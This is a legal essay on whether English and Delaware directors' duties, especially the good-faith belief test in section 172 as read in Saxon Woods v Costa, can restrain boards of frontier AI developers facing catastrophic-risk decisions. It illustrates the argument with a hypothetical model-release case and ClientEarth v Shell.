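# Directors' duties and catastrophic risk at frontier AI developers: can good-faith belief tests be enforced?

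## What directors owe, to whom, and how frontier AI developers are organised

Directors' duties are the legal obligations of the people who sit on a company's board. The board makes the company's largest decisions, or picks the managers who make them, and company law limits how directors may use that power. Broadly, they must act for the company rather than for themselves, and pay proper attention. The same general rules apply to a family bakery and to a frontier AI developer, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

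These rules fit frontier developers awkwardly because of the harm the developers might do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly, a warning noted in the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Most of the people whom such a catastrophe would hurt own no shares in the company and have no contract with it. Courts often apply a good-faith belief test, judging directors by whether they honestly believed that a decision served the required end, not by whether the belief was correct. A director who sincerely but wrongly thinks a dangerous model is safe may have broken no duty. Whether anyone could enforce the duties against such a director, before or after the harm, is a hard question in both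 English and American law.

### To whom directors answer

Under section 170 of the Companies Act 2006, directors in England owe their general duties to the company, not to its customers, neighbours or the public. *AI and Directors' Duties*, a note to clients by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the seven duties in sections 171 to 177. They include promoting the success of the company, using independent judgment, exercising reasonable care, skill and diligence, and avoiding conflicts of interest. In WilmerHale's view, AI neither adds to these duties nor changes them, but it does change the circumstances in which directors must perform them. The firm was writing for companies that use AI, but the Act makes no separate provision for companies that build it.

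American company law is state law, and Delaware's matters most because most large US companies are incorporated there. Delaware judges say directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders try to enforce those duties by voting and suing, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter about OpenAI and Anthropic. Only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic notes in explaining its own structure.

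Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The example is strong partly because the deal was a sale of the whole company for cash, and in such a sale Delaware directors have to seek the best price they can reasonably get. In everyday decisions, a board has much more room to be generous to outsiders if it can connect this to the company's long-run interest.

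One defence of leaving outsiders out of directors' duties is that many of them can protect themselves by contract. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better terms or walk away. The general public cannot, as Anthropic points out, because it has no contract with the company through which to charge for bearing a risk. Economists call a cost that falls on people who never agreed to it an externality. Lawmakers deal with externalities mostly outside company law. An injured person can sue the company in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and a regulator can fine it, but the injured person ordinarily cannot sue the directors for breaching their duties as directors. This is also true of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and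 a stated public benefit.

### How courts judge a director

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for their own or someone else's benefit. Suppose a board buys a data centre without reading the engineer's report, and the building turns out to be worthless. If one director voted for the purchase because her brother was the seller, the complaint is about loyalty. If no one had an interest in the sale and the directors were lazy, the complaint is about care.

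The same purchase shows the difference between a subjective test and an objective one. Under a subjective test, the judge asks whether the director actually believed the data centre was a good buy. Under an objective test, the judge compares her with an outside standard, such as what a reasonable director would have done, and a reasonable director would have read the report. The lazy director therefore passes the subjective test but fails the objective one. A judge applying a subjective test need not take the director's word for it, and may decide that nobody in her position could have believed what she claims. English law uses both tests. Broadly, judges assess the duty to promote the company's success by the director's honest belief. They measure care against a reasonably diligent person in the same job, and expect more of a director who has special knowledge.

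Delaware law distinguishes between a standard of conduct, which sets out what directors should do, and a standard of review, which courts use to decide whether directors are liable. The standard of review is usually laxer. Directors are supposed to use the care of an ordinarily careful person, but courts find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent. A board that ignores an engineer's report may therefore fall short of the standard of conduct and still face no liability.

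Delaware's best-known standard of review is the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made an informed decision, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The court will not second-guess the decision unless the claimant rebuts part of that presumption. English judges have no formal rule of that name, but they are also reluctant to substitute their own commercial judgment for a board's.

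Because directors owe their duties to the company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. If the board will not sue its own members, a shareholder who meets some preliminary requirements can bring a derivative claim, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, not to the shareholder.

An exculpation clause is a provision in a company's charter, its founding document, that frees directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware has allowed such clauses since 1986, the year after its supreme court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. A claimant seeking damages from directors protected by such a clause must show disloyalty or bad faith, because even gross carelessness is not enough. Under English law, section 232 of the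 Companies Act makes these clauses void.

### Catastrophic risk

In discussions of AI, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm far greater than that of an ordinary industrial accident. People in the field have never agreed on a threshold, but the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) put one into law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;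 or evading the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is low compared with the harms discussed in the wider debate. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, recalls Anthropic's warning that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people, so "catastrophic" covers everything from a serious train crash to human extinction. The statute also sets no numerical threshold for "material", so lawyers could disagree about whether a small probability of an enormous loss counts.

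SB 53 places its obligations on developers, not on their directors personally, but it increases the chance that a board will have something in writing about catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. However, an assessment need not contain a probability, and many risk assessments do not.

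### The developers and their boards

OpenAI has had its present structure since October 2025. Its business is OpenAI Group PBC, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not the only one that can remove them, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. At the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the business's board, and in July 2026 the Foundation announced that two more people would join both boards. Anyone on both boards has duties to the business and separate duties to the charity's purposes.

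Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). That majority is four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on the remaining seats and on most other matters. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Members of the public can now own shares, but they cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

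Alphabet and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations as of early 2025. Their founders hold shares with ten votes each, which gives Larry Page and Sergey Brin together just over half the votes at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg a clear majority at Meta.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, no longer stands alone. It began in 2023 as a Nevada company and acquired the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then absorbed it on 2 February 2026, the date given in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The board at the top is therefore SpaceX's, and SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). It had left Delaware only in 2024, a reminder that a company can change the law that governs its directors. Musk can elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares,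 and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing made ahead of its own listing, adds that he can elect the rest too for as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

| Developer | Legal form | Governing law | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Anthropic PBC | Listed public benefit corporation | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders control the vote on the rest |
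| Alphabet | Listed ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes |
| Google DeepMind | English subsidiary of Alphabet | England and Wales | Alphabet, through its ownership of the shares |
| Meta | Listed ordinary corporation | Delaware | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Business within SpaceX, a listed ordinary corporation | Texas (SpaceX) | Musk, through his SpaceX shares |

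The law of the place where a company is registered governs its directors' duties, wherever the directors meet or the engineers work. English law therefore applies only to directors of English companies, and among the developers in the table that means Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The directors of the English subsidiary owe their duties to the subsidiary, not to Alphabet or the group as a whole. Alphabet can remove them by an ordinary shareholder vote, which limits their independence in practice.

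Alphabet's own directors do not automatically owe English duties as well. Someone whose instructions a board habitually follows can count as a "shadow director" under the Companies Act, but under section 251 a parent company does not owe its subsidiary a director's general duties merely because the subsidiary's board habitually follows its instructions. If Alphabet's board in California decides to release a model that researchers in London built, the directors' duties in making that decision come from Delaware law.

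### The release case

An invented example, the release case, shows how these rules apply. A developer's board has to decide whether to release a new model. Release would earn the company $5 billion, and the company's shares are worth $500 billion in total. (Anthropic's were worth about $1.1 trillion at its public offering price, based on The Tech Portal's figures.) The company's safety team has told the board that releasing the model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost outsiders $5 trillion. Some directors think this estimate is far too high.

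On the same facts, directors' duties differ between an English company, an ordinary Delaware corporation and a public benefit corporation (PBC).

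## The English test of honest belief

Under section 172(1) of the Companies Act 2006, a director "must act in the way he considers, in good faith ...". If the release case came before an English judge, the argument would start with these words.

The word "considers" means that the judge must look at the director's own opinion. Each director has to form one, even though the board decides together, as GC100's *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018) points out. (GC100 is an association of general counsel and company secretaries at large listed companies.) Two directors who vote the same way can therefore be in different legal positions if one believes in the decision and the other took a bribe to support it.

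"Most likely" requires a director to compare the courses open to the company at the time. A director who picks the one she thinks best has not broken the duty just because it turns out badly. The Act does not define "success". GC100 takes it to mean, for most commercial companies, long-term value that will benefit shareholders. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), what counts as success and how to achieve it are both matters for the director's good-faith judgment. "Members" are, for practical purposes, the shareholders. Directors must also have regard to wider matters, including the community and the environment, but only in the course of pursuing the company's success.

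That leaves "in good faith", the phrase on which the Supreme Court had to rule in 2026.

### How judges built the test

The test is much older than the Act. Lord Briggs (2026), in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)*, took its classic statement from *Re Smith and Fawcett Ltd* (1942). The directors in that case had refused to register a transfer of shares, under articles (the company's internal rulebook) that gave them an "absolute and uncontrolled discretion" to do so. In the leading judgment, Lord Greene held that directors must act honestly in "what they consider—not what a court may consider" to be the company's interests, and not for some collateral purpose. Later judges extended the principle to all of a board's discretionary powers, including its general power to run the business.

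Lawyers call this test subjective, but Lord Briggs explained that they mean only that a judge will not overrule directors just because he disagrees with them about what was best for the company. The judge must still find, as a matter of fact, that the directors held the view they now claim to have held.

Smith and Fawcett gave no guidance for directors who had no view at all. In *Charterbridge Corporation Ltd v Lloyds Bank* (1969), a company called Castleford had guaranteed the overdraft of its group's main company and given the bank a charge over its property as security. Nobody had considered Castleford's interests separately from the group's (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1969). The bank argued that the directors needed to consider only the benefit of the group as a whole. Mr Justice Pennycuick rejected this because each company in a group is a separate legal entity and its directors may not sacrifice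 it to the others. He asked instead whether "an intelligent and honest man" in the position of a Castleford director could reasonably have believed that the deal was for Castleford's benefit. He decided that such a man could, and the bank won.

The Charterbridge test is objective but lenient. The judge asks whether a reasonable director *could* have believed the decision was good for the company, even if most would not have. If so, the court treats the directors as if they had held that belief themselves, according to Madoff Securities v Raven (2013), as cited in vLex's entry for *Charterbridge Corporation Ltd v Lloyds Bank Ltd*. The directors of an English subsidiary such as Google DeepMind might well need this test if they approved a project simply because Alphabet wanted it. A judge would usually find that a reasonable director could have thought the project good for the subsidiary, because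 a subsidiary depends on its parent for money and computers.

Regentcrest v Cohen (2001) is the case judges most often quote for the subjective test. A company in liquidation sued two of its former directors over a board resolution they had voted for. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that the issue was whether the director honestly believed that what he did was in the company's interests. It did not matter whether it really was, or what the judge would have done in his place. According to CMS's *Comfort to directors making commercial decisions when company faces financial problems*, the judge was wary of hindsight and took into account how fraught the period had been for the board.

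He added that where a decision plainly caused the company substantial harm, the director "will have a harder task persuading the court" that he honestly believed it was in the company's interests. The test is still whether the director held that belief, not whether it was reasonable, but the more implausible the belief, the stronger the evidence that he did not hold it. If the judge concludes that he was foolish enough to believe it, there is no breach. The relevant harm is harm to the company, so a decision that was terrible for outsiders but profitable for shareholders would not raise the same suspicion.

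Re HLC Environmental Projects (2013), published by The National Archives, put further limits on the subjective test. A director had caused a struggling company to pay him and an associated company. Meanwhile, another company, FRIE Grupo, held an option that was bound to leave the struggling company owing it a large sum, which FRIE Grupo later put at about £1.59 million. By then the director also had to consider creditors' interests, but his barrister argued that it had not occurred to him that FRIE Grupo was a creditor.

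The judge did not believe this, but he also explained why it would have failed as a defence. The subjective test applies only if there is evidence that the director actually considered the company's interests. Otherwise, the objective Charterbridge test applies. The judge extended the objective test to cases where a director did think about the decision but unreasonably overlooked "a very material interest", such as that of a large creditor. In his view this did not second-guess the director, who had never made a judgment on that point for a court to respect. *Directors’ fiduciary obligations to Insolvent Company breached* (Hill, 2018) describes a later High Court case, Ball v Hughes (2017), in similar terms.

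### Saxon Woods v Costa

Francesco Costa, unlike the directors in these cases, was both sincere about the company's interests and deceitful towards his own board. He chaired Spring Media Investments, the English holding company of a group that did creative work for fashion and beauty brands, and had a substantial indirect stake in it. In 2016 the company and its shareholders agreed to work together in good faith towards an "Exit", meaning a sale of the company or its business, by the end of 2019. The company hired an investment bank in November 2018 and left the sale entirely to Costa, according to *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

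Costa thought that a later sale would bring in much more money. The trial judge found that, from Costa's point of view, a firm offer of $100 million late in 2019 would have been almost the worst possible outcome, because the shareholders might have accepted it. So he stalled, keeping all but one of his fellow directors out of the process and aggressively rebuffing those who asked about it. His instructions to the bank did not cover a sale by the deadline, and he gave the board the impression that the company was keeping to its agreement when he knew it was not. The deadline passed without a sale, and the pandemic then devastated the business and ended any prospect of a good price.

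Saxon Woods, which held 22.33% of the shares, brought a petition for unfair prejudice, a remedy for shareholders harmed by the way others ran the company. It asked the court to make Costa buy its shares at what they would have been worth if the sale had gone ahead in 2019.

The courts gave three rulings, each with different reasoning:

- In 2024 the High Court judge, Simon Gleeson, found unfair prejudice but no breach of section 172. He summed up Costa's attitude to his colleagues as "they will thank me in the long run". Since Costa sincerely believed he was acting in the best interests of the company and its investors, he passed the Regentcrest test. The judge ordered him to buy the shares only if a later hearing showed that the company would have received a final offer of more than $75 million, net of debt, by the end of 2019.
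- In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that Costa had breached section 172 because he had deceived the board, which was dishonest and therefore not in good faith. It also held that he had no right to substitute his own strategy for the one in the shareholders' agreement. It removed the condition and ordered him to buy the shares.
- On 14 July 2026 five Supreme Court justices unanimously dismissed Costa's appeal. They agreed that he had breached section 172, but for a different reason, and left open whether departing from the shareholders' agreement would have been a breach by itself.

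Costa's case in the Supreme Court rested partly on grammar. In the phrase "he considers, in good faith", the words "in good faith" seem to modify "considers". On that reading, a director who has honestly decided what is best for the company may pursue it however he likes, even by lying to the board. Saxon Woods replied that good faith must govern both the director's thinking and his conduct. Lord Briggs accepted that a strict grammatical reading might favour Costa, but he preferred the wider reading for three reasons.

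Lord Briggs began with the older law. Section 170 of the Act requires judges to interpret the statutory duties in line with the judge-made rules they replaced. Judges had adapted those rules from the duties of trustees, whose loyalty they measured by an objective standard. It had never been enough for a trustee to say that he sincerely thought he had been loyal. In an 1878 case, directors who had improperly paid the company's capital out to shareholders pleaded that they had acted in good faith. Sir George Jessel replied that he would not "dive into the recesses" of a man's mind to see whether he thought a dishonest act was an honest one. Lord Briggs found nothing from before 2006 to suggest that a court should defer to a director who was secretly working against his own board's decision.

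His next reason came from the duties surrounding section 172. A typical company's constitution has the board run the business collectively and settle disagreements by majority vote. The neighbouring sections support that arrangement, and section 171 expressly requires directors to follow the constitution and use their powers only for proper purposes. If section 172 allowed a lone director to mislead the board in pursuit of his own strategy, it would undermine the governance that the rest of the chapter protects.

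Finally, Lord Briggs found it incredible that the Act's drafters meant to require directors to think in good faith but not to act in good faith. He wrote that the result would be "a recipe for chaos and paralysis in corporate governance".

This last reason is weaker than the first two. By Lord Briggs's own account, Costa had plainly breached section 171 as well, so the narrow reading of section 172 would not have left directors like him free to do as they pleased. The legislative history is also inconclusive, and Lord Briggs did not find it particularly helpful. The reformers who prepared the Act considered an express duty of honesty but decided against it in 2000 because they could not predict how judges would interpret it. Costa could argue that the omission was deliberate, but other passages in the reform documents assume that directors already had a duty to be honest with the company.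 The argument from the older law is the strongest, because Parliament had told the courts to consider that law.

### Loyalty instead of dishonesty

The Court of Appeal had relied on Ivey v Genting Casinos (2017), the leading case on dishonesty. Under Ivey, a judge establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then asks whether his conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Costa knew he was misleading the board, and his confidence that a later sale would make everyone richer did not make that honest. The effect, according to Erskine Chambers' *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa [2025] EWCA Civ 708* (2025), is that conduct that contravenes objective standards of honesty is a breach, whatever the director thought of the end result.

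Lord Briggs reached the same result without Ivey. He reasoned that the law needs a test for dishonesty where the defendant may have had no earlier relationship with the victim, as in theft. A director already owes the company a duty of loyalty, so the judge can ask directly whether he was disloyal. A lie would be good evidence of disloyalty but is not essential to it. This approach is somewhat broader than the Court of Appeal's. For example, a director might never say anything false but arrange for an important report to reach the board only after it has voted. It is debatable whether ordinary people would call him dishonest, but it is easier to say that he was disloyal.

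A director who keeps things from the board can be disloyal to the company itself. Lord Briggs reasoned that, as far as Costa's conduct was concerned, the other directors were "the human manifestation of the Company". He also held that a director who disagrees about how best to promote the company's success must bring that view to the board. He relied on Item Software v Fassihi (2004), in which the Court of Appeal held that a director's basic duty of loyalty could require him to disclose even his own misconduct.

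After the ruling, the test of what is best for the company is still subjective. If a judge finds that a director genuinely held a view on this, the judge must accept it, even if it was unreasonable, subject to the Charterbridge and HLC exceptions for directors who did not really consider the matter. The judge decides objectively whether the director pursued that view loyally, and it is no defence that the director thought so.

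Lawyers writing about the ruling disagree over how much it changed. The winning side's barristers describe the section 172 test as "an essentially objective one" in Erskine Chambers' *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb calls the ruling largely confirmatory, and Henderson's post on an Oxford law blog, *Saxon Woods Investments Ltd v Costa*, calls it an evolution rather than a revolution. The more cautious descriptions fit the judgment better. Lord Briggs described the approach to a fiduciary's loyalty as "essentially objective", but in the next paragraph he confirmed that the court starts by accepting a director's genuine business judgment.

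### Four versions of the release case

Imagine that the developer in the release case is an English company whose constitution gives it no purpose beyond its shareholders' benefit.

Suppose a director reads the safety team's report, thinks its estimate of catastrophic risk is absurdly high, says so at the meeting and votes for release. She has not breached section 172, even if every expert in the field would disagree with her. Her colleagues know what she thinks and why, so she has not acted disloyally. A claimant could argue that nobody in her position could have believed the risk was negligible, but AI researchers disagree widely about such risks, so a low estimate is weak evidence of insincerity. The claimant would do better to argue that she breached her duty of care under section 174.

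*The hidden evaluation.* The chief executive, who is also a director, learns before the meeting that the model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid. He honestly thinks that release is best for the company and that the test result would needlessly frighten the board, so he leaves it out of the papers. His sincerity might have protected him under the trial judge's approach in Saxon Woods, but it does not under the Supreme Court's.

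The facts differ slightly from Costa's, because he was undermining a strategy his board had already chosen, whereas this board has yet to decide anything. But the Supreme Court's reasoning is that the decision belongs to the board and that directors must not bypass it by concealment, as hiding the evaluation does. The claim would be strongest if a director had asked about test results and the chief executive had said that there was nothing to worry about. It would be weaker if the result was one of several hundred and he had left most of them out to keep the board papers short. The judge would then have to decide whether he was keeping the result from the board or summarising.

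A board might receive the safety team's report but spend the meeting on prices and launch dates, without ever discussing the risk. The directors have considered the company's interests, so Charterbridge does not clearly apply. A claimant would rely on HLC Environmental to argue that they had overlooked something very material. A judge might not agree, because the overlooked interest in HLC was that of a creditor whom the director already had to consider, not that of the general public. The claimant could try to avoid this difficulty by pointing to the danger to the company itself.

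Even if the objective test applied, the directors might pass it. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy the company. Shareholders can lose no more than the $500 billion their shares are worth, so a 0.5% chance of losing everything costs them $2.5 billion on average, half of what release would earn. A reasonable director could therefore believe that release was good for the shareholders, even if she fully accepted the safety team's estimate. According to the explanatory notes to the Companies Act, a director acting in good faith is also not liable for a failure of process that would not have changed his decision. The duty of care is again more promising for a claimant, who would still have to show that the carelessness caused the company some loss.

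Another director thinks the safety team's estimate is too low. The board has voted to release the model in March, and she is in charge of the launch. She secretly tells the engineers to run another six months of tests while assuring her colleagues that everything is on schedule. She believes that a catastrophe would ruin the company and that the board will be grateful to her later.

This is very close to what Costa did. The board had chosen a course and entrusted her with carrying it out, and she used that position to follow a different course while misleading her colleagues. She has breached section 172 for the same reason as the chief executive who hid the evaluation. The ruling does not depend on whether the secret plan made the company more or less cautious, or on whether the director who made it was right about the danger. If she had thought the delay would be bad for the company but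 good for humanity, her position would be worse, because she would not even have believed that she was promoting the company's success.

In practice she might be more exposed than he is, because a six-month delay to a $5 billion product costs the company money immediately, in an amount an accountant can estimate, while the hidden evaluation costs it nothing unless something goes wrong. The law still lets her resist openly by arguing for a delay, having her dissent recorded in the minutes, declining to run the launch, or resigning and giving her reasons.

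### What a public warning would prove

Some leaders of AI developers have said publicly that the technology might cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, as head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is difficult, for several reasons, to argue under section 172 that someone who says such things and then approves a powerful new model cannot be acting in good faith.

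Suppose the chief executive in the release case told an interviewer that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. He was probably talking about the whole industry over many years, but the board is deciding on one model. He may think that this model adds almost nothing to the danger, or that a more careless rival will release something similar if his company holds back. He could sincerely hold either view and still believe the 10% estimate.

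The good-faith belief test also concerns the company's success, not the safety of the public. In the release case, the shareholders' average loss from a catastrophe exceeds the $5 billion gain only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. A director who put the chance at 0.5% could admit this in court, agree that the release was dangerous for everyone else, and still say truthfully that he thought it would benefit the shareholders. If the 10% had been his estimate for this particular release, the average loss to shareholders would be $50 billion, ten times the gain, and a judge would want to know how he could have thought the release good for the company. A claimant therefore needs a statement about the particular model, and such statements are more likely to turn up in internal messages than in interviews.

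General warnings are still useful in court. If the chief executive claimed that he had never considered the possibility of a catastrophe, the interview would be evidence against him. If he had kept a worrying evaluation from the board, the interview would help to show that he understood what the evaluation meant and had not left it out because he thought it trivial. But he could also use the interview in his defence, as evidence that he took the danger seriously and reached an honest view.

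A warning in a company document, such as the one in Anthropic's prospectus, is weaker evidence of what any one director believed. Lawyers draft risk warnings partly to protect the company from investor claims, and they tend to include every danger they can think of.

### Is a test of belief empty?

A sceptic would say that section 172 hardly restrains anyone. Only the director knows what she thought, and almost any decision can be defended as good for the company in the long run, especially as she has considerable freedom to decide what success means. Boards also control their own records. GC100 advises them to take a consistent approach to minutes, "whether brief or detailed", and a judge can learn little from a brief minute about what anybody believed. Regentcrest allows a judge to infer bad faith from an absurd belief, but it is hard to call a belief about AI risk absurd when there is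 no agreed way to measure the risk. A director who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million may be badly wrong, but proving that she is lying would be difficult.

Courts regularly decide what people believed, in fraud cases for example, without depending on the defendant's word. In Saxon Woods the trial judge could compare Costa's instructions to the bank with what he had told the board. At an AI developer, the evidence might include test reports, drafts of the board papers, messages between executives and accounts of the risk given to regulators or insurers. If a director told an insurer that a model was dangerous and told the board a week later that it was safe, she would have trouble persuading a judge that she believed both. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, a claimant who can prove that a director deliberately misled the board no longer has to show that the director was insincere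 about the company's interests.

I find that reply convincing for directors who lie or conceal things, but it does not cover directors who are sincerely optimistic, and Saxon Woods itself shows why.

The trial judge heard about all of Costa's deceptions and still concluded that he sincerely believed he was serving the company. Costa lost because of how he had treated his board, and a claimant could not rely on similar conduct against a director who shares all her information and argues her case openly.

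Proving a state of mind is also slow and expensive. The trial took 15 days in October and November 2023, and the Court of Appeal hearing took another three, according to the case history filed with the UK Supreme Court. The final ruling came six and a half years after the deadline Costa had let pass. The dispute was over the sale of one private company, and the shareholder had a large stake and a clear financial reason to sue.

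## Being allowed or required to consider the long term and outsiders

Company law can allow directors to consider an outsider's interest, require them to have regard to it, or require them to protect it. For example, a new model might help someone attack a city's power grid. If directors *may* consider the city's residents, a board that never thinks about them has broken no rule. If directors *must have regard to* the residents, the board has to think about them but can still release the model. Only a duty to *protect* them would limit what the board can decide.

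Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations are allowed, but not required, to consider the long term and outsiders. In Revlon v MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board may consider other groups as long as shareholders get some rationally related benefit. A developer may therefore pay for safety research on the grounds that accidents would drive customers away. Directors of English companies are required to consider both, because section 172 lists matters they must have regard to when deciding what will promote the company's success.

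Company law seldom goes as far as protecting outsiders. Creditors come closest to being protected, since the UK Supreme Court held in BTI v Sequana (2022) that their interests become paramount once an insolvent liquidation is inevitable. Lawmakers usually protect the public through other statutes, which bind the company itself. For instance, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to keep their activities from endangering the public, so far as is reasonably practicable.

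### The six factors in section 172

Section 172(1) names six matters, and the list is not exhaustive. In the release case they might come up like this:

| Factor | How it might arise in the release case |
|---|---|
| (a) Likely long-term consequences | A catastrophe in three years' time could ruin the company |
| (b) Employees' interests | Safety staff might resign if the board overrules them |
| (c) Relationships with suppliers, customers and others | Customers want the new model soon, but would leave after a serious accident |
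| (d) Impact on the community and the environment | Outsiders could lose $5 trillion |
| (e) A reputation for high standards of business conduct | The company has promised in public to test its models thoroughly |
| (f) Fairness between shareholders | The founders might gain from a quick release in ways that small investors do not |

Only factor (d) covers harm to the public as such. On the safety team's figures, release would cost outsiders $25 billion on average (0.5% of $5 trillion) and earn the company $5 billion. A director has to consider the cost to outsiders, but she does not have to give the two sums equal weight. If she concluded that release was bad for the public but best for the company, section 172 would favour release.

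Margaret Hodge, a minister responsible for the Companies Bill, told MPs in 2006 that "have regard to" meant "think about" and was not about ticking boxes. The Act's explanatory notes add that lip service is not enough. In practice, a board complies by getting information on the factors relevant to a decision, discussing them and keeping some record that it did so. It need not work through all six factors every time.

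Since 2019 large companies have also had to publish an annual section 172 statement describing how the directors had regard to the six factors. An English company the size of Google DeepMind needs one. A typical statement lists the groups affected by the business, says how the board keeps in touch with them and gives a few examples of decisions. It is the company's own account, usually written by its staff, and no rule requires the company to disclose how much weight the board gave to anything it discussed, such as the effect of a decision on the community.

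The statement might be more useful to a claimant than to an ordinary reader. If the directors wrote in it that the board had carefully considered the public before each release, but the minutes showed that the board never discussed the subject, a judge would have reason to doubt their other evidence. Under section 463 of the Act, a director who knows that a statement in the strategic report is untrue can be liable to the company for any resulting loss.

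### ClientEarth v Shell

No English court has ruled on directors' duties and catastrophic AI risk. The closest precedent concerns climate change, another danger that builds up over years, affects almost everyone and takes scientific expertise to explain.

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to bring a derivative claim against Shell's eleven directors. Mr Justice Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, refused in May without a hearing. ClientEarth then asked for a hearing, and he refused again in July, in a longer judgment that dealt with its new arguments.

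ClientEarth argued that the world's move away from fossil fuels threatened the value of Shell's business, and that the directors were mismanaging this danger to the company. It did not claim that the directors owed a duty to people whom floods or heatwaves might harm. In 2021 the board had adopted a plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth objected that the plan set no absolute target before 2050 for emissions from customers' use of Shell's products, which make up the vast majority of an oil company's emissions. The interim targets covered emissions per unit of energy sold, which can fall while total emissions rise. ClientEarth also criticised Shell's new oil and gas projects and its reliance on carbon capture and offsets.

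According to ClientEarth, directors considering climate risk at a company like Shell had six specific duties, which followed from their general ones:

- to base their judgments on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion
- to give climate risk appropriate weight
- to take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profits and resilience as the economy moved towards the 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement
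- to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets
- to keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors
- to take reasonable steps to make Shell comply with its legal obligations

A claimant could draw up much the same list for an AI developer by changing a few words, so the judge's reasons for rejecting it matter. Trower agreed with Shell that the duties were too vague to enforce against individuals. He also found that they conflicted with the principle that directors decide for themselves how much weight to give each section 172 factor, did not fit that section's subjective test, and added needlessly to the duty of care in section 174.

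By July ClientEarth was arguing instead that the duties followed from the board's own decision to adopt a net zero strategy. It said that even if a judge should not choose the strategy, he could make the directors carry it out properly. Trower rejected this distinction because deciding how to carry out a strategy is as much a commercial decision as choosing one.

#### Irrationality and the duty of care

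ClientEarth's lawyers argued that proving irrationality would prove a breach of section 172. The judge, Mr Justice Trower, disagreed and, following Regentcrest, treated irrationality as possible evidence of bad faith rather than as a breach in itself.

The duty of care in section 174 is stricter because its standard is objective and rises with a director's own expertise. A retired banker on a developer's board must meet the standard of a competent non-executive director, while a machine-learning researcher on the same board must also use her knowledge of models.

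Even so, the test Trower applied was whether the decision fell outside the range reasonably available to the directors at the time, not whether a judge would have made the same one. ClientEarth had to show that there was no basis on which the directors could reasonably have thought their actions were in Shell's interests.

ClientEarth failed partly because of its evidence. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who had collected the views of scientists, economists and energy analysts but said he was not an expert in their fields. The judge, Mr Justice Trower, gave his opinions very little weight. ClientEarth argued that it should not need expert witnesses just to get permission, but Trower thought that a charge of unreasonableness against a whole board was too serious to make without them. ClientEarth also had not shown that there was a universally accepted way for Shell to reach its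 targets.

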